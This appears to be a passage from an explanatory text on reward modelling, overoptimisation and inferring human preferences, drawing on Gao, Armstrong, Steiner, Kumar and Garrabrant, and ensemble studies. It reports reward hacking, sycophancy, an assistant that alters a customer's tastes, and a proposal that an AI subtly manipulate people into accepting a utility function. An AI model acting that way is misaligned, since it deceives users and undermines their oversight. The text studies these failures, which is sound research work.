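The simplest remedy is to stop training near the peak. In eight matched pairs of runs in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the policies' scores on a chess-style rating fell between their peak and the end of training, by an average of 60 points when the judge answered without reasoning and 130 when it reasoned first. Keeping the best version of each policy would have avoided these losses.

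The reward usually keeps rising after quality has peaked, so developers need another measure of quality to find the peak. People can judge quality directly, but detecting small changes this way is expensive. If people prefer a new version of the policy to the previous one 52% of the time, it takes about 2,500 comparisons to distinguish this from an even split with reasonable confidence. A second reward model is much cheaper, but it may share the first one's errors.

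Stopping optimisation also doesn't improve the reward model. It limits the damage, but the policy misses any further improvement it could have learned from a better reward.

### The cost of staying close

Gao and colleagues found in their reinforcement learning experiments that the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, a policy trained with the penalty earned a higher score than one trained without it, but its true quality was no better. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

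The penalty can also hold back real improvement. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* tried penalty weights from 0.1 down to 0.002. Among the versions of each policy with recorded KL measurements, the best quality rating was 357 with the strongest penalty and 1,122 with the weakest. These runs lasted only about 260 steps, so they don't show whether a weak penalty would still be best in longer training.

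Aouad and colleagues propose that the limit on KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons justifies raising the limit by only about 0.7. Their rule doesn't give an initial limit, and one that suits best-of-n selection may not suit reinforcement learning, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence both to improve quality and to overoptimise.

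### Fresh human labels

Developers can also keep retraining the reward model on people's judgements of the policy's latest replies, as Christiano and colleagues did with clips of gameplay. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) presents this as a way to tackle reward hacking.

Checking selected replies rather than random drafts puts people's effort where the errors are. In the example of the forged certificate, someone who checks 1,000 random drafts will find about one forgery, while someone who checks ten replies, each selected from 1,000 drafts, will find about six. Combining several reward models may catch some of these errors with less effort, though Oprea and Bâra note that such combinations still miss some errors that a policy can exploit.

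Gao and colleagues calculated how much the loop might help reinforcement learning. If developers refit the reward model so that training takes k equal stages, quality increases by

β × d × ln k

If α is 1, β is 0.5 and the total distance is 4, quality reaches about 1.2 with a single reward model. With four stages, each covers a distance of 1 and adds 1 to quality, for a total of 4. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. Using stages does not reduce the ordinary noise in the scores, because that noise affects α.

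Experiments by Razin and colleagues support this more directly. Reward models trained on the policy's own replies judged those replies more accurately and gave them scores that were further apart. They were worse at judging replies from the public dataset, so a test on those older replies could make labels on the policy's own replies look harmful.

Each round requires new human work, which delays training. The steeply diminishing returns that Aouad and colleagues describe may not apply to this work, because their proof assumes that nobody uses earlier results to choose which replies to compare. They leave the case where people do use earlier results for future research.

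New labels also can't correct an error that people don't notice. If the forged certificate fools the people checking the replies, the next reward model will give forgeries high scores too.

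## Why agreement with people does not settle what they want

Suppose developers had a model that correctly predicted every choice, rating and remark a particular person would make in every situation, however strange the policy's actions became. The policy would have no errors in the model to exploit. The developers would still have to infer what the person wants, because the same behaviour can be consistent with very different desires.

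### Losing badly or losing well

A man plays chess every evening and nearly always loses. He may be trying to win but playing badly, or he may be losing on purpose, perhaps because his opponent is his young daughter. An assistant meant to help him should suggest strong moves in the first case and plausible blunders in the second. A model that predicts every move he makes is not enough to determine which case applies, because both explanations fit the same moves.

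Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They divide a person into a *reward function*, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, bias and carelessness:

behaviour = planner(reward function)

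Even an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation can't rule out any reward function from that behaviour alone. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Whatever an AI system then does on the person's behalf, it falls short of the best result under some reward function by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

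A learned scorer has the same problem. One version of the Bradley-Terry formula multiplies d, the difference between two scores, by a reliability number r. If 69% of customers choose the false promise of an 8K screen over the truthful reply, the formula fits equally well with r at 1 and d at 0.8, or with r at −1 and d at −0.8. In the second case, customers value the truthful reply more but tend to pick whatever they value less. Reversing the signs of r and every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so held-out choices can't be used to distinguish the two scorers. Developers sensibly assume that r is positive, but they can't infer this from the comparisons.

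*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions can be used interchangeably to make them. The two scorers are also interchangeable for predicting choices, but a policy trained to earn high scores from one would make the false promise, while a policy trained on the other would tell the truth.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

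Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They describe three absurd pairs that fit anyone's behaviour.

| Planner | Reward function | The chess player on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
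| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Wants every blunder he makes |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Always does what he likes least |

Each of these pairs of a planner and a reward function needs a program only slightly longer than the shortest one that produces just the behaviour. No pair can be much shorter, because applying the planner to the reward function reproduces the behaviour.

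An account we would accept probably needs a longer program because, unlike the absurd pairs, it has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment, seeing the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account has to treat this as a bias and give its size for each product.

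Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture and support it mostly with qualitative reasons. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might combine goals with imperfect planning, since people seem to plan. If so, a search for the shortest program could find roughly the right goals and planning process.

They show more firmly that if a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, so does the pair with both reversed, and that the reversal adds only a few symbols to the program. An account in which someone pursues the opposite of what they value is therefore about as simple as the correct one. A strict search for the shortest program might still select the correct pair because it is a few symbols shorter, but only if none of the absurd pairs is shorter still.

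### Assumptions that would narrow the answer

People infer each other's preferences all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

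One such assumption is that r is positive. Others might be that people choose better when they are rested, or that "I wish I hadn't bought that" reports a mistake. Training usually relies on the stronger assumption that people pursue what they value, with random errors. This rules out the explanations that a chess player wants nothing or always does what he likes least, but not the explanation that he wants every blunder he makes. It also leads to wrong conclusions about anyone who errs consistently. If most customers believe the false promise, a scorer fitted under this assumption will count the promise as something they value. Armstrong later looked for weaker assumptions in *partial preferences*, the limited comparisons people make in their own thinking.

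Evidence about how someone reaches a decision could also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat it, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice stays in. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. If we could read the procedure in her head, we would see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she stays in when the estimate is high or low. But we would first have to know what each part of the procedure stands for, which is hard in a computer program and much harder in a brain.

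The ambiguity matters more when the AI can change the person's behaviour. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a simple agent that repeatedly presses one of two buttons and changes buttons whenever an outsider presses a switch. The agent could be learning from the switch which button is worth pressing, or it could always prefer the same button and the switch might be interfering with its choice. Similarly, an advertisement that changes what a customer buys could be informing the customer or manipulating them.

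Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour serves that reward function badly. Being almost sure of the right reward function may not prevent this. Suppose an assistant can serve a customer's existing tastes, for a value of 10, or turn him into someone who is delighted by any screen. His behaviour after the change would be worth 6 by his old tastes and 100 by his new ones. If the assistant gives only a 5% chance that the new tastes are the ones that count, changing him has an expected value of

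0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 6 = 10.7

so an assistant that maximises expected value will change him.

### More than one acceptable answer

Each of these examples has a right answer that the observer can't identify. The chess player, for instance, knows whether he is trying to win. Charlie Steiner, who writes about how AI systems could learn human values, doubts that there is always a single right answer. In *Goodhart*, he argues that even someone who knew the exact state of a person's brain could reach several different but acceptable conclusions about what that person wants.

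Steiner argues that people are physical systems, and that inferring preferences from a physical system requires choices that the facts about the system don't settle. Suppose a customer has set a spending limit on her bank card and tries to get round it late at night. We could treat the limit as part of her, like a resolution, or as an obstacle in her surroundings. We could infer her preferences from what she does at noon or from what she does at midnight. When the two conflict, we could follow the later choice, the calmer one or some compromise. Depending on how we decide, we will infer different preferences, even if we agree on every fact about her.

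A reader objected that this shows only that good answers are hard to find, not that none exist. The reader pointed out that nobody expects a description of a person as pursuing goals to be exact, so what matters is whether some set of goals describes the person well enough. Steiner replied that he was mainly arguing against a habit of assuming that people have a utility function and judging an AI's results against it. He wanted a way to say that an AI is misaligned without relying on such a standard. The reader still found it confusing to call the standard wrong for being hard to apply, and Steiner agreed that he needed to make his claim clearer.

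*Goodhart*, the last essay in the same series, states more clearly that several good answers may exist and that the facts about the person don't single one out. The reader's objection doesn't refute this claim, but the claim is much weaker than saying that people have no values an AI could get right or wrong. For example, every reasonable account of the customer who asked for an 8K screen implies that she doesn't want a screen that isn't 8K.

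Steiner accepts that assuming people have true values does no harm in easy cases. If trainers reward dolphins for each piece of litter they bring, the dolphins may learn to tear the litter into smaller pieces, but everyone knows that the trainers wanted a clean pool. His argument applies where reasonable accounts of a person give conflicting answers about what they value. In those cases, he would compare the inferred values with each other, since there are no true values to check them against.

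### A check by the same judge

Even when everyone agrees on what a good result would be, it can be hard to tell whether an AI has produced one. *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant, argues that a human model makes this harder. In their transit example, the designers first run the system on data from an invented city, then test it on stranger invented cities. Each time, it produces a sensible-looking network with supporting arguments and measurements. The designers must then decide whether to trust it with the real city.

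The answer depends on how often bad designs also look good to the people checking them. Suppose 90% of good designs look good to them. The table compares three systems, using invented numbers.

| | No human model | Human model, no better at design | Human model, better at design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs that are good | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Bad designs that look good | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Good designs among those that look good | 90% | 50% | 80% |

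For the system without a human model, the check raises the chance of a good design from 50% to 90%. The other two systems have learned what people approve of, so their bad designs pass as often as their good ones, and passing the check doesn't make a design more likely to be good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers and gets higher marks, but whose marks become a poorer guide to how well the student knows the subject.

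The last column shows a limit of the argument. Learning from people can also make a system better at the task. If 95% of its designs were good, the system would be the safest of the three even though the check was worthless. The argument therefore establishes that human approval is weaker evidence about a system that models approval, but not that such a system does worse work.

Leaving out the human model doesn't make the check fully independent either. If designers keep rejecting flawed designs and repairing the system, they may arrive at one whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this effect to be weaker because the selection happens less often. A team might go through a few dozen rounds of repair, whereas a human model may score more than 100,000 replies in one training run. OpenAI's user trial of the flattering GPT-4o update was too close to the training to be an independent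 check, since both used thumbs-up ratings.

Some tasks can be checked without relying on anyone's approval. A reader of the essay pointed out that transit is unusual because much of a network's quality can be judged by travel time and reliability, whatever people think of it. The designers could simulate journeys on the proposed network, and a shop could compare its assistant's claims with the product table, but nobody has a similar measure of whether a reply to a grieving customer was kind.

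### Other risks, and the case for modelling people anyway

Kumar and Garrabrant add several risks that come from the information in a human model. One is that a programming error could make a system pursue the opposite of what people want, which would be worse than a similar error in a system that only solves puzzles. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind when it trained GPT-2 on human preferences. A bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. OpenAI had told its raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only such text, in fluent English.

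A system that understands people can also use that understanding to manipulate them or hide what it is doing. If it accurately represents people's values and cares about them, outsiders might gain leverage over it by threatening those values. The remaining two risks are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer. A system built to predict people might also develop parts that pursue their own goals, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling increases this last risk only slightly.

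Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that avoiding human models would sacrifice too much usefulness. In his framework, each bit of information about what people want halves the range of behaviours a system might adopt, so 20 bits narrow a million possibilities to about one. A system with less of this information has to leave more behaviours open, which makes it less useful. Shah therefore thought research on avoiding human models would matter only if developers could settle for weaker systems, for example under strong global coordination or because one group was far ahead of the others.

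*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a later conversation in which the two sides came closer. Shah argued that how much a system learns about people depends largely on its task, since a physics system needs to know little about them, even if people train it, while a marketing system needs to know a great deal. Garrabrant replied that a system gets more information about people when they judge its reasoning as well as its results. Shah agreed, and guessed that such feedback might increase the information about people in a physics system tenfold, a number he said he had made up, and add about 1% in a marketing system.

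Christiano wanted approval-directed agents to receive feedback on their reasoning, so the concession matters for them. But withholding that feedback is also risky, because a system judged only by its results may reach them in ways nobody has examined. Garrabrant thought these two kinds of risk were hard to compare and wanted researchers to work on both. Shah was more confident that human oversight could prevent manipulation. He also thought that a system without human models would become more dangerous as it grew more capable, since it could learn about people quickly if it had a reason to. Still, he favoured steering AI towards tasks such as physics and engineering rather than sales.

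*Thoughts on Human Models* itself gives several reasons why human models are hard to avoid. People's preferences are the most direct source of information about what would be useful, and written objectives tend to leave out things people care about. Imitating human thought may also be the best way to do some tasks well. Even a task that seems neutral reflects the people who set it. For example, a transit network is for human passengers, and a puzzle shows what its designer finds interesting.

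The essay suggests that a system trained in virtual worlds would be less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Today's language models learn from human text, so leaving out the reward model doesn't give their developers an independent check. That check has to come from evidence that doesn't depend on human approval, where such evidence exists.

### Preferences without the reasons behind them

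Kumar and Garrabrant treat success as satisfying people's actual preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions that goal. It uses the term *preferentist* for a group of views on which people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, rational agents maximise expected utility, and an AI is aligned if it satisfies one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

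Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from reasons and values, often while deciding. Many of these values are *thick* concepts, such as honesty or cruelty, which both describe and judge an action. A customer may reject a reply because it is evasive, but a scorer trained on her choice is given only the rejection, not her reason for it.

A single score also implies that people can always weigh their values against each other. Suppose a customer can't decide between a cheap screen and one made by a company that treats its workers well. A scorer can represent this only as a tie. If the shop takes five dollars off the cheap screen, its score rises and breaks the tie. But the customer may still be unable to choose between the two screens, even if they would rather pay less for the cheap one.

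Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention one alternative, which is to give each option a range of values and infer a preference only where the ranges don't overlap. The cheap screen might have a range of 3 to 7 and the other 4 to 6. If the first range rises to 3.1 to 7.1, the two still overlap, so the choice remains undecided, as it does for the customer. An assistant using such a model could describe the choice to her instead of making it. But if overlap always meant indecision, the model would also fail to capture her preference for the discounted screen over the same screen at full price, so it would need another rule that a lower price for the same screen is better.

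They accept that learning a reward can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. For broader systems, they propose aiming for standards suited to the system's role instead of preferences, and they say everyone affected should help negotiate those standards. For example, a shop assistant held to the standard of a good assistant would not lie about a screen, even if the customer would rate the lie highly.

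Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their arguments as brief and don't claim that any is decisive. The case against a single score is convincing for customers who can't weigh their values against each other. The case for role-based standards leaves more unresolved, because someone has to decide whether a particular reply meets the standard. In large-scale training, that decision will usually fall to a model of human judgement again, now predicting whether people would call the reply honest rather than whether they would prefer it. It could still reward a lie that people fail to recognise. But asking about honesty separates the customer's need from her belief, which her choice combined. She picked the false promise because she needed an 8K screen and believed that this was one. If developers know both, they can check her belief against the product table.

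## When models of one person disagree

Comparing a customer's beliefs with the product table can correct her mistakes about a screen, but it can't resolve conflicts between her preferences. If she asks for the cheapest screen in the morning and the most impressive one in the evening, a model of her judgement still has to combine both requests into one score.

### Where the contradictions come from

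The wording of a question can change the answer. "Would you pay $200 more for a sharper picture?" may make a customer think of films, while "Would you take $200 out of your savings for a sharper picture?" may make her think of the rent. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Stuart Armstrong writes that different wordings can bring to mind different mental models of the same issue, or lead to different judgements within one model. The answer can also depend on who asks the question and when.

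Preferences can conflict even when the question is clear. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people want to save lives and don't want to kill anyone. They rarely have to choose between the two, so their everyday behaviour shows little about which matters more to them.

Contradictions can also come from the observer's choice of model. Charlie Steiner points out that "I like dancing" and "I like tasting sugar" describe him in different ways. In the first, dancing is a part of his day, like taking the bus, while in the second, tasting sugar is a momentary sensation. Both descriptions are reasonable, but an AI that modelled him only in the second way might keep him at home eating sugar all day, which he doesn't want.

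Models that agree on familiar cases can disagree on unfamiliar ones. Steiner gave an example in the discussion of his 2019 critique, *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. One person wants to be healthy, and another wants to keep their body as it is, organ by organ. With today's medicine, the two wishes may lead to the same treatment. With much more advanced technology, the first person might be happy to become a cyborg, while the second would refuse. An AI that has seen only today's patients can't tell which of these wishes a particular patient has.

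### Partial preferences and one-step questions

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for combining one person's contradictory preferences into a single utility function. He gave the approach at least a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI, and a 95% chance of producing some ideas that would be very useful for other methods.

The agenda starts from *partial preferences*, which are comparisons that someone makes in their mind between two situations that differ in only one respect. Examples are wishing to be rich rather than poor and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging. Each has a *weight*, which measures its strength. Armstrong revised the definition in *Toy model piece 1* because his first version couldn't express a thought as simple as "the more people smile, the better the world is".

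Armstrong's proof concerned only behaviour, so he avoids its result by defining preferences as comparisons people make in their heads. He acknowledges that this definition is a normative assumption, since no fact compels us to call these comparisons preferences. He also expects identifying preferences to be harder than combining them.

People have few of their preferences in mind at any given moment. A customer comparing screens isn't thinking about politics or music, though she could answer a question about either. Armstrong therefore includes the judgements she would make, even silently, if something briefly raised the subject, such as a friend's question or an item on television. He calls these prompts *one-step hypotheticals*. Each must be short and the first to reach her within some period, such as a week.

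Armstrong sets these limits because a long conversation can create new preferences, and an AI that will act on the result has a reason to steer the conversation. But nobody can ask one person thousands of questions if each has to be the first she is asked that week. The AI therefore has to estimate what she would think, so the method needs a good human model before it can begin.

A reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or merely force people to choose. Armstrong thought they would do a bit of both. He expected the answers to contradict each other more often than answers to ordinary questions do, but thought the pattern of contradictions would be informative.

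### From many preferences to one score

Suppose a customer is choosing between a small, a medium and a large screen, and wants both to impress her visitors and to save money. The synthesis works as follows, using invented numbers.

The AI first collects her answers to different wordings of the same comparison. Her wish to impress visitors gets weights of 5, 6 and 7 in three wordings, so the AI uses the average, 6. Her wish to save money has an average weight of 4.

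She has compared only the small screen with the large one, so the AI has to *generalise* each preference to the medium screen. It then *normalises* both preferences to a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies each value by the weight of the preference, and *adds* the results.

| Screen | Impresses visitors | Saves money | Total with weights 6 and 4 | Total with weights 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
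| Medium | 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Large | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

With weights of 6 and 4, the medium screen scores highest, although it ranks first under neither preference. Armstrong expects the sum to produce such compromises because preferences are rarely completely opposed. In his example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online games.

Suppose the customer also wishes that she didn't care what visitors think. This is a *meta-preference*, a preference about her own preferences. In Armstrong's scheme, it changes the weights of her other preferences instead of scoring the screens directly. If the meta-preference has a weight of 5, it reduces the weight of impressing visitors from 6 to 1, and the small screen wins. If it has a weight of only 2, the weight of impressing visitors falls to 4, and the medium screen still wins by 6 to 4. Armstrong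 intends this, since he doesn't think a vague wish to be different should overrule a strong desire.

The method also removes preferences that rest on false beliefs. If a customer wants a particular screen because she wrongly believes it has 8K resolution, the method keeps her preference for 8K but removes her preference for that screen. However, Armstrong says that if someone is selfish or bigoted, their utility function will be too.

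The choice of scale can matter as much as the weights. Suppose the shop stocks ten screens, and the customer likes one, dislikes another and has no opinion on the rest. If we scale each preference so that its best option is one point above its average, the liking has a range of about 1.1 and the dislike a range of 10. With equal weights, the dislike dominates the sum. In *Toy model piece #2*, Armstrong calls a similar result acceptable and even desirable, because a dominant dislike rules out only one option, while a dominant liking would rule out all but one.

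### A robot that sorts eggs and cubes

Armstrong worked through a longer case in *Full toy model for preference learning*. A robot sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins, and its preferences are slightly inconsistent. For a red cube, it prefers the correct bin to the wrong one by 20, the correct bin to the floor by 12, and the floor to the wrong bin by 12. The last two preferences imply a difference of 24 between the bins, not 20.

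*Toy model piece 5* gives a way to find the scores that fit such comparisons best. For each comparison, it takes the difference in score that the preference calls for, subtracts the difference that the utility function gives, and squares the result. Stronger preferences count for more. If we multiply each square by the weight of the preference, the utility function minimises the total of

weight × (weight − difference in score)²

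With the floor at 0, this gives the right bin a score of 10.46 and the wrong bin −10.46. The robot gives slightly less weight to blue eggs (17, 9 and 9), so the right bin scores 8.60 for them and the wrong bin −8.60.

The robot also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 1, that cubes and eggs should matter equally. This lowers each weight for cubes by 1 and raises each weight for eggs by 1. The same formula then gives 9.84 for cubes and 9.22 for eggs, which are closer to equal. A meta-preference with a weight of 1.5 would have made them equal.

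The robot also has a meta-preference about the synthesis itself: any preference whose strength varies between wordings should get less weight. How much this changes the result depends on how much weight the designers give to the standard method, and nothing about the robot determines that weight.

The model shows that the arithmetic can work when someone supplies the preferences and weights. Armstrong added the small variations between wordings himself and assumed that machine learning would recognise them as noise, so the example doesn't test whether an AI could extract preferences from a person.

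As an alternative to averaging, Armstrong suggests in *Toy model 6* explaining the contradiction to the person and asking for a verdict. If the customer reaches the same verdict whatever order she hears the arguments in, that verdict is a strong candidate for what she really wants. If small changes in the order or the time allowed change her mind, her preference is probably weak. Even a stable verdict prevails only if she places great weight on her own reasoning. Armstrong doesn't think people should always give up a view when they can't find the flaw in an argument against it.

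### Objections to the synthesis

Wei Dai objected to the generalising step. He values positive conscious experiences but has no idea how to extend this preference to every possible world, because he can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having one. He considered this a very hard philosophical problem and didn't see how standard machine learning could solve it. He suggested studying how people extend their values when they do philosophy, and then perhaps teaching an AI to do the same.

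Armstrong replied that the problem belongs to an earlier step, *symbol grounding*, which means working out what the concepts in a person's head refer to in the world. He agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this, so the difficulty remains. His agenda does offer some ways to limit the damage, such as giving less weight to preferences about extreme situations, or using the ideas a person associates with a concept when the concept itself no longer clearly applies. For example, someone who wants "natural" products may really want them to be healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those ideas are easier to apply in an unfamiliar world.

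Steiner thinks people have preferences only under some model of them, so he placed the finished utility function in the AI's model, not in the person. On this view, the AI's task is to model people as they want to be modelled.

Armstrong largely agreed, and said this was one reason he wrote of synthesising the function instead of learning it. He had a similar experience when he ranked the *Star Wars* films. He had no complete ranking in his head until he constructed one, and he thought he would have produced a substantially different one at another time or in another mood.

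In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner also complains that Armstrong's agenda requires people to design too many parts by hand. He compares this with image recognition, where large models with almost no hand-designed features beat systems built from steps that people could understand. He is particularly wary of meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them.

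A reader of the critique proposed a simpler method. The AI would find every reasonable way to generalise a person's values, construct cases where these generalisations disagree, and ask the person about those cases. Steiner doubted that this would work, because people make contradictory statements about strange cases and spend too little time thinking about them. Armstrong's test of whether a verdict survives small changes could help show which answers to trust, but it can't supply a stable answer if the person doesn't have one.

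Others doubted that a utility function was the right end product. One reader accepted the need for some formal synthesis but worried that each conversion on the way to a utility function could introduce more errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' concern about people who can't weigh two values against each other also applies here.

Armstrong wants a utility function, though he doesn't claim that people resemble one, because an AI that modifies itself is more likely to keep a utility function unchanged than other kinds of goals, and because designers can move it more easily from one system to another. He also expects human preferences to become fixed before long, so he would rather build something stable now than let unstable preferences drift. Someone who expects people to keep changing their minds has less reason to accept this argument.

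Finally, a person might reject the result just because a machine produced it. Armstrong suggested involving the person in the synthesis and, if the utility function seemed safe enough, perhaps having the AI subtly manipulate them into accepting it. A reader replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less, and that letting them alter the function would be better. Manipulation also fits badly with the rest of the agenda, which limits its questions so that the AI can't influence the answers.

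### Disagreement as a warning

In a series of essays from 2021 and 2022, Steiner proposed comparing models of a person with each other instead of with a set of true values. Each model predicts what the person will do and implies what they want. Where reasonable models broadly agree about what the person wants, an AI can rely on them. Steiner calls this region the *domain of validity* of the person's preferences, by analogy with Newton's laws, which are accurate only well below the speed of light.

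Outside that region, the models give conflicting answers. They may still make identical predictions about the person's behaviour, so accurate prediction doesn't show that an AI is inside the region. Steiner treats the conflict as a sign that the person's preferences no longer apply, and he wants an AI to avoid such situations. In *Goodhart*, he argues that the whole idea of human preferences breaks down in these situations, and that none of them leads to an indescribably wonderful future.

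Even if an AI avoids these situations, it can still resolve an ordinary conflict badly or model people in a way they would object to. Steiner wants it to learn people's meta-preferences about how to do both. He lists several unsolved problems, including how to compare preferences between models that describe the world in different terms and how to turn a person's wishes about being modelled into changes in the learning procedure.

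Armstrong gives a somewhat similar example in a later podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). An AI learns from pictures of faces, with "happy" written on the smiling ones and "sad" on the others, so it can earn its reward by attending to either the face or the word. Later it becomes able to change the words, and the words and faces no longer match. At that point it should generate several candidates for what the reward might mean, instead of continuing with whichever it happened to learn.

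A huge number of possible features could fit the same training data. If every training picture shows the same digit twice, one above the other, a person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A program could classify the pictures equally well by any single curve in either digit. Armstrong says that new pictures, even without labels, can show which features actually vary separately. He thinks that how easily values extend to new environments is more a question for experiment than for theory.

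### Ten models of one diner

Even an AI with several good models has to combine their scores before it can act. In an example from Steiner, an AI has ten models of someone's taste in food and is looking for the best possible meal. Nine of the models give a strange meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth gives it 1,000 out of 10. The average is

(9 × 2 + 1,000) / 10 = 101.8

The table compares this with an ordinary meal that all ten models rate 8. It also includes a third meal, which nine models rate 9 and one rates −50 because that model accounts for a possible allergy. The last rule subtracts the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread around their average.

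| Meal | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: ten scores of 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Strange: nine scores of 2, one of 1,000 | 101.8 | 2 | 2 | −197.6 |
| Possible allergy: nine scores of 9, one of −50 | 3.1 | 9 | −50 | −14.6 |

The mean selects the strange meal, because one enormous score outweighs nine poor ones. If only the strange meal and the ordinary one are available, all the other rules select the ordinary meal. The median ignores a single extreme score in either direction, so it protects the diner from one absurdly high score but also discards the only warning of a possible allergy. The minimum and the penalty for spread both take that warning into account.

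The strange meal also shows why normalising matters. If the AI limited every model to scores between 0 and 10, the strange meal would average 2.8 at most, and the mean would select the ordinary meal too. But this limit also weakens serious warnings. If no score could fall below 0, the meal with the possible allergy would average 8.1 and narrowly beat the ordinary one.

Steiner argues that an average would be appropriate if one of the models were true and we didn't know which. He prefers pessimistic rules because he thinks several models can be acceptable at once. But caution can be sensible even when a true answer exists, because searching for the highest score tends to turn up meals that some model badly overrates.

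### Ensembles of reward models

Engineers face a similar problem when they train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, on the same human comparisons. The models usually agree about replies like those in the training data but may disagree about the unusual replies that optimisation produces.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and

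mean − λ × variance

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. Suppose four reward models give the shopping assistant's forged certificate a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 5, while all five give an honest reply 1.5. The forgery has the higher mean, 1.8, but its minimum is 1, and with λ at 0.5 the variance penalty reduces its score to 0.52. Both cautious rules therefore choose the honest reply.

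The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues had done with a similar model. They trained five smaller reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. In some experiments they also reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 drafts, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) gave higher final quality than a single reward model. The improvement was up to about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were reversed. Quality never declined under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it declined under the mean when labels were reversed.

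In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which significantly reduced quality. Ensembles also added to the benefits of larger reward models and more data.

### When every member makes the same mistake

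An ensemble helps only when its members make different mistakes. If none of the five reward models was trained on forged certificates, all five may give a forgery a score of 5. The mean and the minimum are then both 5 and the variance is zero, so every rule for combining the scores selects the forgery.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how much the members' training history affects this. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, each with a different random seed. They then turned each model into five reward models per task, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 reward models per task and size.

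On familiar data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones for summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two reward models built from different language models each picked the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time, both for summaries and for replies in a dialogue. Reinforcement learning made the disagreements larger. Reward models built from the same language model were more likely to overestimate the same outputs.

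Ensembles of either kind did better than single reward models, and those whose members came from different original language models did best. For combining the members' scores, the minimum was worse overall than the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation.

Some failures remained even with the most varied ensembles. Policies rewarded for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and policies rewarded for general quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants rewarded for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts. All the models in an ensemble gave high scores to these features, so comparing their scores did not reveal the failures.

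These results are less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues, but the two studies don't directly conflict. Coste and colleagues treated the large reward model's scores as the true quality, so their results couldn't show any flaw that model also missed. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and looked for specific faults in the outputs.

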